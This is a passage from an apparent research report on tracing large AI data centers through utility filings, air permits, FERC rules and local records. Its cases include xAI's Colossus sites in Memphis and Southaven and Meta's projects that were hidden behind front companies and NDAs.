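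Much of the capacity that Dominion connected in 2023 and 2024 was probably not originally planned for AI. If equipment took about three years to arrive then, as it does now, developers committed to many of those sites before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They could still have filled the finished buildings with AI chips. The surge in engineering letters in late 2024 fits the AI boom much better, but this is an inference from the timing.

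Dominion's published forecasts don't name the customers. They show only that 8 of 49 customers accounted for 84 percent of demand in 2023. Dominion has each customer's meter readings, contracts and growth plans, and it tracks land purchases. PJM requires a written justification for each adjustment and posted Blackwell's letter online, but the letter describes Dominion's customers only as groups. State regulators receive a separate data-center forecast in Dominion's long-range resource plan.

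The public therefore sees totals for the utility and the zone, plus planning slides that cover individual substations but omit the customer's name. PJM withholds a zone's total when the load comes from a single large customer, as it did for Baltimore Gas & Electric's zone. A total would reveal the most in these cases, because it would show one company's consumption.

### Federal action since October 2025

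Federal authorities have started to rewrite the rules for connecting large loads, but by early December 2026 they had not made customers' connection requests public. The Energy Department began the process on October 23, 2025, when developers in some regions faced waits of up to seven years. It asked FERC to take charge of connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. By the conversion used earlier, 20 MW would supply roughly 10,000 to 11,500 H100s. According to the law firm White & Case, the department also wanted standard study deposits, joint studies of loads and power plants, and customers to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause.

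FERC's first major decision after the proposal, in December 2025, concerned data centers beside power plants. According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, FERC found PJM's rules for these arrangements so unclear that PJM treated similar applicants differently. In April, FERC (2026) accepted part of PJM's new terms and ordered further changes. The dispute was about rates and conditions of service, not disclosure.

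On June 18, 2026, FERC answered the department's broader proposal with orders to six grid operators, whose regions account for nearly two-thirds of US electricity load. FERC set the threshold at 50 MW (about 25,000 to 29,000 H100s) for customers connected above 69 kilovolts. Each operator had to defend its existing rules or propose better ones, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026).

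Under the orders, the operators must consider publishing a searchable online database of requested large-load services, with the aggregate amount requested, the planned upgrades and their estimated costs, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*. This would be close to a public register. But the requests come from "eligible customers", which Wilson and Li explain are generally the utilities that buy transmission service, not the data centers they supply. The database would probably show how much load a utility had asked to serve without naming the companies behind it, though the list of upgrades could still help outsiders locate a project.

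FERC wants the database mainly to show who causes the cost of new lines, and lets each region adapt the idea. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia, Gilchrist and colleagues) compared the operators' existing policies with FERC's five criteria and found them weakest on cost-shifting and transparency.

Operators filed their main replies on November 16. Five of them proposed extensive changes to their rules, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). In addition to PJM's plan for a joint one-year study, Howland reports proposals on flexible loads, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency. Interested parties have 30 days to respond, so FERC will probably not rule before mid-December.

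FERC has rejected most of a separate PJM plan, which would have cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), the commission said in October that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. States still control retail sales, the choice of utility and the siting of data centers. A federal rule requiring utilities to publish each retail customer's request could face the same objection, so a full public register may need action by the states or Congress.

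## Memphis: a cluster that ran before its grid connection was ready

Dominion typically starts supplying power to a data center three years after ordering the equipment. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI had an AI data center, called Colossus, running 47 days after announcing it. The local utility published fairly accurate information about the site, but most of it only weeks before the computers started or months afterwards.

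Large grid connections in Memphis are handled by Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that runs the regional grid and generates the power that MLGW distributes. A request for 5 MW or more requires a system impact study, and a load above 100 MW also requires a vote by TVA's board.

### The first 150 MW

xAI announced the project on June 5, 2024. It had picked a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis, which closed in 2022, and planned to install up to 100,000 H100s. MLGW's managers had already negotiated with xAI. Its board and the city council knew nothing until the announcement, according to a complaint that Data Center Dynamics reported that summer.

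The factory's old substation could supply 8 MW immediately. WREG reported that MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told a council briefing in July that the utility would raise this to 50 MW by August 1. xAI would build a second substation, for 150 MW, by 2025. xAI wanted the 150 MW by the end of the year, but MLGW noted on slides dated July 9 that TVA's board had yet to approve it. The Memphis coalition (2024), a group of environmental and community organizations, cited those slides in a letter opposing the request.

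Colossus went live on July 22 with 8 MW from the grid and 14 mobile generators of 2.5 MW each, according to Data Center Dynamics. The total of 43 MW could power roughly 21,000 to 25,000 H100s by the conversion used earlier, while the grid connection alone could have powered fewer than 5,000. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, from the following day, confirms that xAI was operating in the building.

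Cleanview, an energy-data firm, gives a later start date of September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. The first chips may have started running in July and the full cluster in September. xAI says it built the 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days. If xAI finished in September, it started building in May, before the public had heard of the project.

The table measures the main events from the July date.

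| Date | Event | Days from first operation |
|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2024 | xAI announces the project | 47 before |
| July 9, 2024 | MLGW tells the council about the 150 MW request | 13 before |
| August 1, 2024 | Planned upgrade of the old substation to 50 MW | 10 after |
| November 7, 2024 | TVA's board approves 150 MW | 108 after |
| May 5, 2025 | MLGW reports that it is supplying all 150 MW | 287 after |
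| February 11, 2026 | TVA's board approves another 150 MW | 569 after |

Readers of the local press could have learned the size of the project a little sooner, though still with less than six weeks' notice. The coalition's letter cites a Daily Memphian article of June 11 for the estimate that xAI would take five percent of MLGW's daily load.

The November vote came too late to give early warning. TVA's (2024) meeting summary mentioned only a "greater than 100-megawatt firm power arrangement" and did not name the customer. The resolution appears on TVA's website under "CTC Property LLC (xAI)", and TVA posts resolutions within a week of each meeting. According to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'*, by the time of the vote Colossus needed about as much electricity as 100,000 homes and got some of it from on-site gas turbines. The coalition had equated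 100,000 homes with 150 MW. If that comparison is roughly right, the load already existed when the board approved power for it.

### The second 150 MW

xAI soon asked for another 150 MW at the same site and expanded without waiting for it. The company says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. In January 2025, Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty 'Colossus' supercomputer*, reported that MLGW was still working on the first 150 MW and reviewing the second. McGowen told the council that he did not know when, or if, the second load would come online.

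The 200,000 chips were running by early May (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*). By then MLGW was supplying the first 150 MW, with 142 MW going through the new substation and 8 MW through the old one (MLGW, 2025). So the second request came before the chips it was meant for were running, by about four months if it first became public in January.

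MLGW hoped to deliver the second 150 MW by December 2025, but TVA's board didn't authorize it until February 2026 (WHVO, *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*). In August, MLGW was still supplying less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis sites combined, according to a Commercial Appeal report cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The second 150 MW had apparently not arrived more than a year after xAI installed the chips.

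The grid connection was also a poor guide to the cluster's size. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that in June 2026 the site had 340 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 276,000 H100s. That is more power than the two requests combined, even without cooling. An analyst who converted the 150 MW in service into chips would have estimated 74,000 to 86,000 H100s, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure, partly because some of the site's chips are newer than the H100. Grid capacity therefore understated the load in Memphis, whereas contracted capacity overstates it in Virginia. Understating the load is the worse error for anyone trying to detect large clusters.

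### How xAI avoided the wait

xAI did not have to put up a building because it used the factory, which already had a substation, a large water main and a 16-inch gas main. xAI built the new substation at its own expense. MLGW's general counsel, Sink (2024), told TVA that the request needed no approval from MLGW's board or the city council, so TVA's board was the first public body to vote on the power supply.

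Sink also wrote that the results of the engineering studies were confidential under federal law. MLGW nevertheless published the main ones in its *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), slides for a public meeting in August. According to the slides, a load of 50 MW would have no impact on other customers, and 150 MW would require a $1.7 million upgrade to a transmission line. The utility released this much largely because the project was controversial, and might not have done so for a project that drew less attention.

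xAI also installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries. Batteries generate nothing, but they let a data center cut its use of grid power for a while without shutting down. TVA wanted this. Its chief executive told reporters that xAI had committed to install the batteries and to show that it could reduce its load on 30 minutes' notice, Louisville Public Media reported. The batteries thus helped xAI get a grid connection, and the generators let it run without one.

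Official records of the gas turbines were much worse than those of the grid connection. xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department, the local air-quality regulator, for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the coalition, counted 35 on the site in aerial photographs in 2025. The department's decision was still pending in May 2025, at least six months after turbines had begun running. That month, MLGW said publicly that it had no authority over power xAI generated on its own property. The department later permitted 15 permanent units.

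Anyone who relied on the permit application would therefore have learned about fewer than half the turbines, and would have learned about them late.

### Colossus 2 and its power plant in Mississippi

xAI repeated the method on a much larger scale at Colossus 2. The data center is on Tulane Road in Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border, and its main power plant is across the border in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site. Cleanview reports that medium-voltage lines carry the electricity from the plant to the data center.

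MLGW's update of May 5, 2025 provided an unusually early clue. xAI had initially requested 260 MW at Tulane Road and had since discussed options of up to 1.1 GW with MLGW. MLGW was not studying any of these options because xAI had not submitted a final request. At the time, the site used no significant amount of electricity.

xAI then brought in portable turbines. Mississippi regulators had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. (SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI.) In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, used regulators' emails to establish how many there were. Gaffney gives the regulators' July count as 69 temporary turbines, with a total capacity of about 1,775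 MW. This would have made the plant one of the largest in Mississippi, and for months the public did not know its size.

The state has since upheld an air permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW, Voltgrid News reports. SpaceXAI has agreed with the regulator to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 (Strebig, 2026, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*).

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power in September, more than any other operating AI data center. The whole facility would need 1.1 to 1.3 GW, based on Epoch AI's usual factors for cooling and losses. It was running almost entirely without grid power at the time.

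SpaceXAI eventually requested power directly from TVA in August 2026, Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. On August 20, TVA's board approved "more than 100 MW" for an affiliate called MZX Tech LLC and did not disclose the terms. SpaceXAI agreed to build the lines and transformers. On November 29, Musk posted that the company was connecting Colossus 2 at 500 kilovolts for almost a gigawatt of additional power. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid. What does that mean for ratepayers* confirmed the connection the next day. TVA has still published only the 100 MW minimum, perhaps a tenth of the real amount.

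The site is still growing. Epoch AI (2026) projects 1.5 GW of IT power, or about 1.8 million H100 equivalents. Canary Media counted 720 Tesla battery units in a July satellite image (*xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*). On September 1, Southaven's aldermen approved the design of a 660,000-square-foot "data storage warehouse" opposite the power plant, on land the city had traded to MZX Tech. Musk announced two more data centers in Southaven in late October (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). The warehouse approval shows that planning records can reveal a building when no electricity record does, if the reader knows which company to look for.

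### Other data centers with their own power plants

Many developers now plan to generate power on site, mostly from natural gas. By February 2026, Cleanview had identified 47 such projects across the United States, according to *Silicon Valley is building a shadow power grid for data centers*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Cleanview found them in permits, regulatory filings and earnings call transcripts. One of them, GW Ranch in West Texas, would use more power than Chicago and have no grid connection.

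Majkut and colleagues cite two totals from mid-2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that developers would build more than 40 GW of data centers with on-site power, and another firm, Halcyon, identified 28 GW of gas plants under development to supply on-site power. Like the Texas queue, these totals include projects that may never be built, but a developer that has bought turbines is much more likely to build than one that has only requested a grid connection.

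Meta is working with the gas company Williams on Socrates, a project to build two off-grid gas plants in New Albany, Ohio, near Columbus. Each plant covers 20 acres, and Williams expected to have both running in 2026. When requests to AEP Ohio fell by 57 percent, some of the missing load may have moved to off-grid projects like this one. A shrinking queue is therefore weak evidence that developers are building less.

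In El Paso, Texas, Meta plans to use 813 small generators at another data center. The local utility, El Paso Electric, is a partner in the generator plant and has had to describe it in regulatory filings. When a private company builds the plant, there may be no utility filing.

### Air permits, gas connections and turbine orders

Air permits are the best substitute for a connection request because the regulator normally has to tell the public about an application. Residents of Tucker County, West Virginia, learned of a large off-grid data center from a legal notice in the local newspaper, the Parsons Advocate. State law had removed local officials' usual power to review such projects, so the air permit was one of the few public records left. Residents still learned little from it about the project's purpose, and the developer, Fundamental Data, would not say whether the data center was for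 AI or cryptocurrency, or how many turbines it would use.

A permit gives the power plant's capacity, which should exceed the data center's load because an off-grid site needs spare machines for maintenance and breakdowns. The temporary turbines in Southaven had a capacity of 1,775 MW, 34 to 56 percent more than Colossus 2 seems to have needed in September. The 1.2 GW in the permit was much closer to that need.

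If a developer waits for its permit before building, the application should appear well before the computers run. Both Memphis sites show that a developer can instead start with portable turbines and apply for permanent ones later. This may now be harder, because in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that xAI's original setup in Memphis had broken emissions rules and that such turbines needed permits. But Southaven had 69 turbines six months later, which suggests that the ruling had little immediate effect there.

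Gas connections can come earlier, because turbines need fuel. By the day after Colossus started, xAI had signed a gas service agreement and a contract for firm use of MLGW's pipeline. It also paid for an 8-inch tap on the existing main. None of this required a new pipeline. At Tulane Road, MLGW was studying a request for more gas in May 2025 while still waiting for a final request for electricity. This strongly suggested that xAI meant to generate its own power, although the main power plant ended up in another state.

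These records are usually private. A new interstate pipeline needs FERC approval, and the application is public, but a developer that builds beside an existing pipeline avoids that process. Gas companies know about such customers long before anyone else.

Turbine orders could give the longest warning. Manufacturers of the most efficient models have backlogs of several years, so a developer has to order long before it can generate power. The orders are private contracts, though a manufacturer may announce one, as the aerospace firm Boom Supersonic did when it said its first gas turbines for data centers would go to Crusoe. Portable generators have no comparable delay. At Colossus, the first ones arrived in about May 2024, roughly two months before the cluster started in July.

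### Sites that connect to the grid later

Many of these developers will probably want a grid connection eventually. Grid power is often cheaper, and a site with only its own turbines has no backup when they fail. Majkut and colleagues expect that developers will seek to connect some of the gas plants now under development to the grid over time. xAI asked for grid power at both Memphis sites, and SpaceX says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for a third site, in Arizona. It is therefore reasonable to expect that most large clusters will eventually appear in connection records.

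That may be good enough for an inventory of existing data centers, but it does not help much with early warning, because the developer can file after the computing has started. Colossus 2 already had hundreds of megawatts of chips running when TVA gave its approval. Some developers, like the one behind GW Ranch, do not plan to file at all.

The argument is stronger if it includes inquiries as well as formal requests. A developer that expects to want grid power later has good reason to talk to the utility early, and xAI did. Its discussions with MLGW covered up to 1.1 GW, close to the figure that Musk announced 18 months later. The public could see them only because MLGW chose to publish an update. Under a rule that covered only approved connections, the first electricity record of Colossus 2 would have appeared in August 2026, more than 15 months after that update.

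## Louisiana, Minnesota and Wisconsin: projects filed under front companies and code names

xAI announced its first Memphis data center under its own name, and outsiders then struggled to find out how much power it used. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did nearly the reverse in Louisiana, Minnesota and Wisconsin, where officials approved plans or incentives for a company that the public could not identify. Meta acted through front companies, which a developer forms to buy land or sign applications so that its own name does not appear. It also had officials sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

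This kind of secrecy can hide a project's developer, purpose, size or location. Someone looking for new AI computing capacity often doesn't need the developer's name, because a 2,000 MW data center is worth watching whoever owns it. But if the purpose or size is hidden, the project looks like any other industrial development.

### Louisiana: gas plants for an unnamed customer

Meta's executives met the utility Entergy Louisiana in New Orleans in January 2024, according to *The behind-the-scenes story of how Meta's $10 billion data center came to Louisiana* (Riegel, 2025). In February they told Governor Jeff Landry's team that they liked a state-owned site in Richland Parish (the equivalent of a county). Landry knew they represented Meta, but they did not tell the speaker of the state House or the acting head of the economic development agency.

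Laidley LLC, a Delaware company, was formed on March 15. Landry signed an NDA that took effect on April 23, according to state records reported in *'Gag order'* (Hawkins, 2026). He also had cabinet secretaries and leading legislators sign NDAs that spring.

The first public clue was a tax bill. Meta wanted relief from sales tax on its equipment, so the speaker and the revenue secretary rewrote a rural broadband bill to give data centers a rebate. The speaker told the bill's sponsor that he could not explain why. One legislator asked in committee why a broadband bill now gave tax breaks to AI data centers, but few others seem to have noticed the change, and Landry signed the bill in June. A close reader of the bill could have guessed that someone was planning a large data center in Louisiana, but not where.

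The place and approximate size became public in the fall because Entergy needed permission to build power plants. It applied to the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, on October 30, 2024, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Rule 57 Approval* (2025). The application covered three gas plants totaling 2,262 MW, two of them beside a planned data center at Holly Ridge. If the data center's load matched that capacity, it could power about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100s by the conversion used earlier. Entergy did not name the customer and redacted much of the material, which ran to hundreds of pages, according to Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center*.

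Meta's name became public on November 19, when Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) connected Entergy's application with state filings for "Project Sucre", a data center on 2,250 acres in the same parish. The filings listed Laidley as the company behind the project, and a source with direct knowledge confirmed that Meta was behind both the filings and the application. The official announcement followed on December 4. The developer's name had stayed secret for only 20 days after Entergy applied, or 35 days counting to the official announcement.

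The exact load stayed secret much longer. *Direct Testimony* (Kunkel, 2025), given in April 2025 by an expert witness for two advocacy groups, named Laidley and Meta, but the public version blacked out the data center's megawatts, its share of Entergy's total load and even how it compared with Entergy's largest existing customer. It disclosed that Meta had asked for more power since the application, but not how much. It also gave the plants' capacity and their expected completion dates, December 2028 for the two at the site and December 2029 for the third, and put the cost of a new 500-kilovolt line and related upgrades at nearly $550 million. These details were enough for a fair estimate of the load. Earthjustice's *Louisiana Regulators Asked to Investigate Shady Meta Financing Deal* later put the requirement at more than 2,000 MW.

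The project then grew beyond what the application covered. On March 25, 2026, Entergy applied to serve another large load, and the legal notice, which the Madison Journal printed as *Filing Notice*, mentioned only "a new customer proposing to site a facility in northeast Louisiana". Leaving out the name concealed little this time, because Meta and Entergy announced an agreement on seven more gas plants the same week, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Louisiana’s data center boom reaches new heights* (2026). The ten plants would have a capacity of about 7,500 MW, more than three times that of the first three, according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026). The planned IT capacity in Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* is now 5 GW. That would be enough for about 3.4 million H100s.

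Despite the secrecy, the public had far more warning in Louisiana than in Memphis. People knew about the data center four years before the first gas plant was due, although Meta may start some of the computing sooner on existing power supplies. Entergy learned of the project roughly nine months before the public did.

### Rosemount, Minnesota: "Project Bigfoot"

Xcel Energy, Minnesota's largest utility, was dealing with Meta by June 2021, more than two years before the public learned of Meta's interest in Rosemount, a suburb of Saint Paul. That month, a Meta representative emailed Xcel a draft nondisclosure agreement and asked it to have the city review the terms. Kaszuba reconstructed these events in *How Meta wanted – and got – secrecy for the project* from hundreds of documents that the nonprofit Public Record Media obtained from Xcel, the University of Minnesota and local authorities.

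Rosemount signed a nondisclosure agreement with a front company called Jimnist LLC on July 1, 2022. It required the city to keep secret the identity of the company behind the project and the existence of both the project and the agreement. Rosemount had negotiated the term down from five years to two and added a clause requiring the city to obey the state's public records law. Kaszuba argues that this law does not let a government withhold a company's identity or a project's existence as a trade secret.

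The location became public first. In December 2022 the planning commission held a six-minute hearing on a development plan for part of the university's land. A consultant said the applicant's identity was still confidential, and the commission approved the plan unanimously. City staff had told the commission's chair that she could say a "Fortune 500 company" wanted to build a "high-tech campus". Racket's *What the Hell Is ‘Project Bigfoot’?* (2022) reported the Jimnist name within days, but the name did not reveal which company was behind the project.

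The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission had to approve Xcel's contracts with the data center. Its docket for them has a 2022 number and a title that refers to a "New Large Customer's Minnesota Data Center Project". The state's papers didn't name the customer, and the city's papers identified the site but called it a high-tech campus. Months before Meta's name became public, someone who read both could have suspected that they were about the same project.

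Meta's name became public around the start of September 2023, when papers for the university's regents identified it as Jimnist's owner. The university was about to ask the regents to approve the sale of 280 acres. Until then, its staff had corresponded with a Meta representative who used the alias "Ken Confidential". Xcel named Meta in a regulatory filing at about the same time, after withholding the name since 2022, according to FOX 9's *Facebook parent company plans to build $700M data center in Rosemount*. In October, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission approved the contracts with another Meta affiliate, Amber Kestral, LLC (*Public Utilities Commission approves service agreements for Meta’s data center*, 2023). A search for "Jimnist" alone could therefore have missed the electricity records.

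The city was still using the code name "Project Bigfoot" when it held an open house in November, two months after Meta's name became public, according to Twin Cities Business' *Meta Picks Rosemount for $800M Data Center*. Meta expected to finish the data center by 2026, so the public had roughly two to three years' notice, compared with around five for Xcel.

### Beaver Dam, Wisconsin: 14 months of silence

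Beaver Dam's development corporation works for the city of 16,000 but is legally a nonprofit. On December 1, 2023, it signed an NDA with a front company called Balloonist LLC. The agreement mentioned only a "project", and the corporation could not disclose that the project existed.

The city council nevertheless had to vote in public. In July 2024 it voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second front company, Degas LLC. In November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. Wisconsin Watch found no mention of a data center in either meeting's agenda or minutes, but the November agreement did mention one. A resident who read it could have learned the purpose about three months before the development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025.

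That announcement, 14 months after the NDA, did not identify the company. A news report named Meta as the likely developer in April, and Meta confirmed it in December 2025. The data center should open in 2027, so the February announcement gave at least about two years' notice.

Balloonist had also signed an NDA with Menomonie, in northwest Wisconsin, in February 2024. Two months later, Menomonie's council amended a land-use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centers. The city announced a $1.6 billion data center proposal in July 2025. The amendment was another public clue to a project's purpose, more than a year before the announcement. Balloonist's name on both NDAs would have helped anyone who obtained them to connect the two cities.

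### What each method hid

The table lists the main methods and how long the secrecy lasted. Several were used at once, so a long delay can't be attributed to any one of them alone.

| Method | Example | What it hid | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | Laidley, Louisiana | Developer | 8 months from its formation to the press report |
| Front companies | Balloonist and Degas, Beaver Dam | Developer | 16 months from the NDA to the press report |
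| Code name | Project Bigfoot, Rosemount | Developer and, in city papers, purpose | About 9 months from the first public hearing |
| NDA | Beaver Dam | The project's existence, then its purpose | 7 months until the first council vote; 14 until the announcement |
| Redacted utility filing | Entergy's application | Developer and exact load | 20 days for the developer; over 5 months for the load |
| Customer-confidentiality rule | Xcel's Pine Island contract | All terms of an amendment | Still secret in June 2026 |

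The last row concerns another planned data center in Minnesota. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Data Centers* explains that utilities there may ask to keep a customer's expected load, construction costs and timelines secret, and that the commission reviews each request. In June 2026 Xcel withheld an entire contract amendment as a trade secret, according to *Data Ctr TOP SECRET Xcel post* (2026) on Legalectric, a campaigner's blog.

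The front companies temporarily hid who owned the projects, but little else. Redactions and confidentiality rules matter more for estimating AI capacity because they hide the megawatts, and they can remain in place long after the developer's identity is public. A location is harder to hide for long, because the developer eventually needs a public vote on a particular piece of land.

Companies use these methods widely. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News review of more than 30 data-center proposals in 14 states, found that in most of them local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent front companies. Five elected officials said the agreements barred them from sharing information with their constituents. The true share may be lower, because contested projects are more likely to attract national reporters, but local counts are also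 high. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers. *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) reported that eight of 12 Minnesota cities with known proposals had signed them. Local governments or their development arms had also signed NDAs in four of Wisconsin's seven major projects.

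### How reporters and residents identified the projects

State company registers showed when Laidley was formed and that it registered in Louisiana on July 24, 2024, but not which company was behind it. In the case over the gas plants, Entergy refused to provide the names of Laidley's officers, Laidley's headquarters address or the names of the people Entergy had negotiated with, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Peremptory Exception and Motion to Declare Laidley, LLC and Meta Platforms, LLC* (2025).

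Reporters made more progress by comparing records from different authorities. Axios linked two sets of filings because both concerned the data center site in Richland Parish, but it needed a source to confirm the company's name. In Rosemount, the land seller and the utility each had to name Meta in documents for a public body. Such records are reliable but can appear late in the process.

Public records requests also helped identify projects. The Minnesota Star Tribune used them to establish that "Project Loon" in Hermantown, near Duluth, was a data center, although the city had turned away residents who asked. In Pima County, Arizona, a one-page county memo identified Amazon Web Services as the company behind "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion proposal. A leak to a local news outlet had already revealed the project.

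Kentucky was less open. In March 2025 a man who would not give his name offered a family in Mason County $10 million for its farm on behalf of a "Fortune 100 company". Residents and NBC News later requested records but did not get them, because state law exempts records about a business's prospective location until the business has disclosed its interest. But July records from the East Kentucky Power Cooperative, the regional electricity supplier, described a new customer with a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, which could power more than a million H100s. County officials acknowledged the data center at a public meeting only about a month later. The electricity records gave the project's purpose, size and date but not its developer, which matters less for early warning.

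Anyone who has found a site can follow its construction in satellite images, but images seldom identify the owner.

### Why developers and officials want secrecy

Companies mainly cite competition as their reason for secrecy. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition told Wisconsin Watch that a company does not want rivals to know where it is going or how fast. The argument is a serious one for electricity, because rivals can estimate the number of chips from the requested load just as outside researchers can, which makes the figure most useful for early warning commercially sensitive too.

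Meta told Hawkins that NDAs are standard when sites compete and that they prevent speculation about projects that may never happen. Earlier disclosure would produce more false alarms, because developers often pursue several sites for one data center, as they do in Texas. Meta also said it does not stop officials from disclosing a data center's location or discussing its environmental effects once a project advances. But the agreement that Landry's press secretary signed with Meta bars her from commenting on any information about the company, "public or otherwise", without its written permission.

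Buyers also stay anonymous to keep land prices down, because a landowner who knows that the buyer is worth a trillion dollars can hold out for more. In Mason County, however, the unnamed buyer offered far more than recent local prices, though secrecy may have kept the price from going even higher.

Security justifies a narrower kind of secrecy. Two of the advocacy groups' exhibits in the Louisiana case contained Critical Energy Infrastructure Information, a federal category for technical details that could help someone attack the grid. That risk is a good reason to withhold a detailed network study, but a much weaker reason to withhold a data center's total megawatts, which do not show an attacker how to damage anything.

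Utilities also have a general duty to protect customers' information. That duty makes sense for a household or a small factory, but it works badly for one customer that needs several power plants. Other customers may have to pay for the plants if the data center closes early, and they cannot judge that risk well without knowing the data center's load.

Officials often say they signed NDAs because they would otherwise have learned nothing. Mason County's attorney, John Estill, told NBC News that NDAs are something officials have to accept when courting businesses. Louisiana officials say their NDAs let legislators see sensitive negotiations early. By June 2026, at least 54 elected officials in Louisiana had signed NDAs with the state's economic development agency, including 77 percent of the state Senate. A Shreveport resident who had heard rumors of a data center asked the mayor and several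 legislators about it and got no answer, and all of them had signed NDAs, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026).

Critics reply that officials answer to voters first, and that residents who learn about a project after the main votes cannot influence it. Steven Procopio of the Public Affairs Research Council of Louisiana accepts NDAs as a legitimate tool but says they should be the exception, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *NDAs have become central to the pursuit of Louisiana megaprojects*.

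Some cases suggest that developers can do without this secrecy. Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign an NDA with CloudHQ, but the developer kept negotiating and won preliminary approval. Microsoft bought land in Becker, Minnesota, under its own name, although the city did sign an NDA. Developers can also lose projects because of secrecy. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the developer refused for months to let the mayor disclose details, then withdrew after strong opposition from residents. Tucson's city council rejected Project Blue after similar opposition.

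### Bills to limit the agreements, and proposals to open the filings

In 2025 the Minnesota Senate split 32–32 on a measure to ban local governments from signing NDAs with data-center developers, so the measure failed. Opponents said the ban would drive companies away, and at least one senator voted no because he wanted it to cover every industry.

By January 2026, legislators in Florida, Michigan, New Jersey and Wisconsin had proposed similar bans, and New York was considering limits on NDAs for economic development in general. A narrower Georgia bill would prohibit agreements that hide a data center's electricity or water use. Georgia's approach is probably the most useful for estimating AI capacity, because it targets secrecy about a data center's size while letting the developer's name stay secret for a while.

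After the dispute over Project Blue, Pima County's supervisors voted to end NDAs 90 days before any county body votes on a project. In Beaver Dam, such a rule would have ended the secrecy in April 2024, ten months before the announcement, but only if it covered the nonprofit development corporation that signed the NDA. Braun's less strict standard, that the public should hear about a proposal once it is ready for elected officials to consider, would have led to disclosure there by July 2024.

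None of these measures would necessarily make a utility's files public. A city that is free to discuss a project may not know its load, and the regulator can still let the utility redact that figure.

In March 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy asked the Louisiana commission to require Laidley and Meta to join the proceeding or else dismiss Entergy's application. Entergy had admitted that it had no studies supporting the customer's need for a specific amount of power and did not know why the customer had revised its request. As parties, the companies would have had to answer such questions themselves. Kunkel, testifying for the same groups, proposed that the commission and the other parties review the final electricity contract before approval, because Entergy had based its application on a version it was still renegotiating.

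The commission approved the plants on August 20, 2025. On the same day, a new company, Beignet Investor, was registered in Delaware. It became Laidley's parent, and Meta kept only a 20 percent stake in the holding company, according to Earthjustice, which asked the commission to investigate. A register that recorded a project's owner only at the time of application would not show this change.

The database that FERC has told grid operators to consider could have shown the Louisiana load, but probably under Entergy's name. Regulators can already see more. The Louisiana commission and lawyers for some of the parties received the unredacted testimony under seal, so the state knew the load while the public was estimating it from the size of the gas plants.

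## Ohio and elsewhere: one cluster spread over several sites and grid connections

Meta has been open about Prometheus, a large AI cluster it is building near Columbus, Ohio. But it rents some of the buildings, and another company runs the power plants for other buildings, so a search for Meta's own connection requests would probably find only part of the project. Developers divide projects like this for ordinary commercial reasons, but the division matters for early warning because the rules for large loads usually apply to one site or one customer at a time.

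### Meta's Prometheus: 27 buildings and three gas plants

Prometheus runs the length of the New Albany Business Park, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. It combines conventional data centers, space leased from QTS and Vantage, and 18 tents made of weatherproof fabric over aluminum frames. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 471 MW of IT power running, equivalent to 536,000 H100s, and projected 1,022 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The table splits the projected total according to the increases in Epoch AI's timeline.

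| Buildings | Type | Likely power source | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Conventional, at least one owned by QTS | Grid | 368 |
| 7–12 | Meta tents | Socrates South gas plant | 154 |
| 13–15 | Vantage | Grid | 192 |
| 16–21 | Meta tents | Socrates North gas plant | 154 |
| 22–27 | Meta tents | Socrates the Younger gas plant | 154 |

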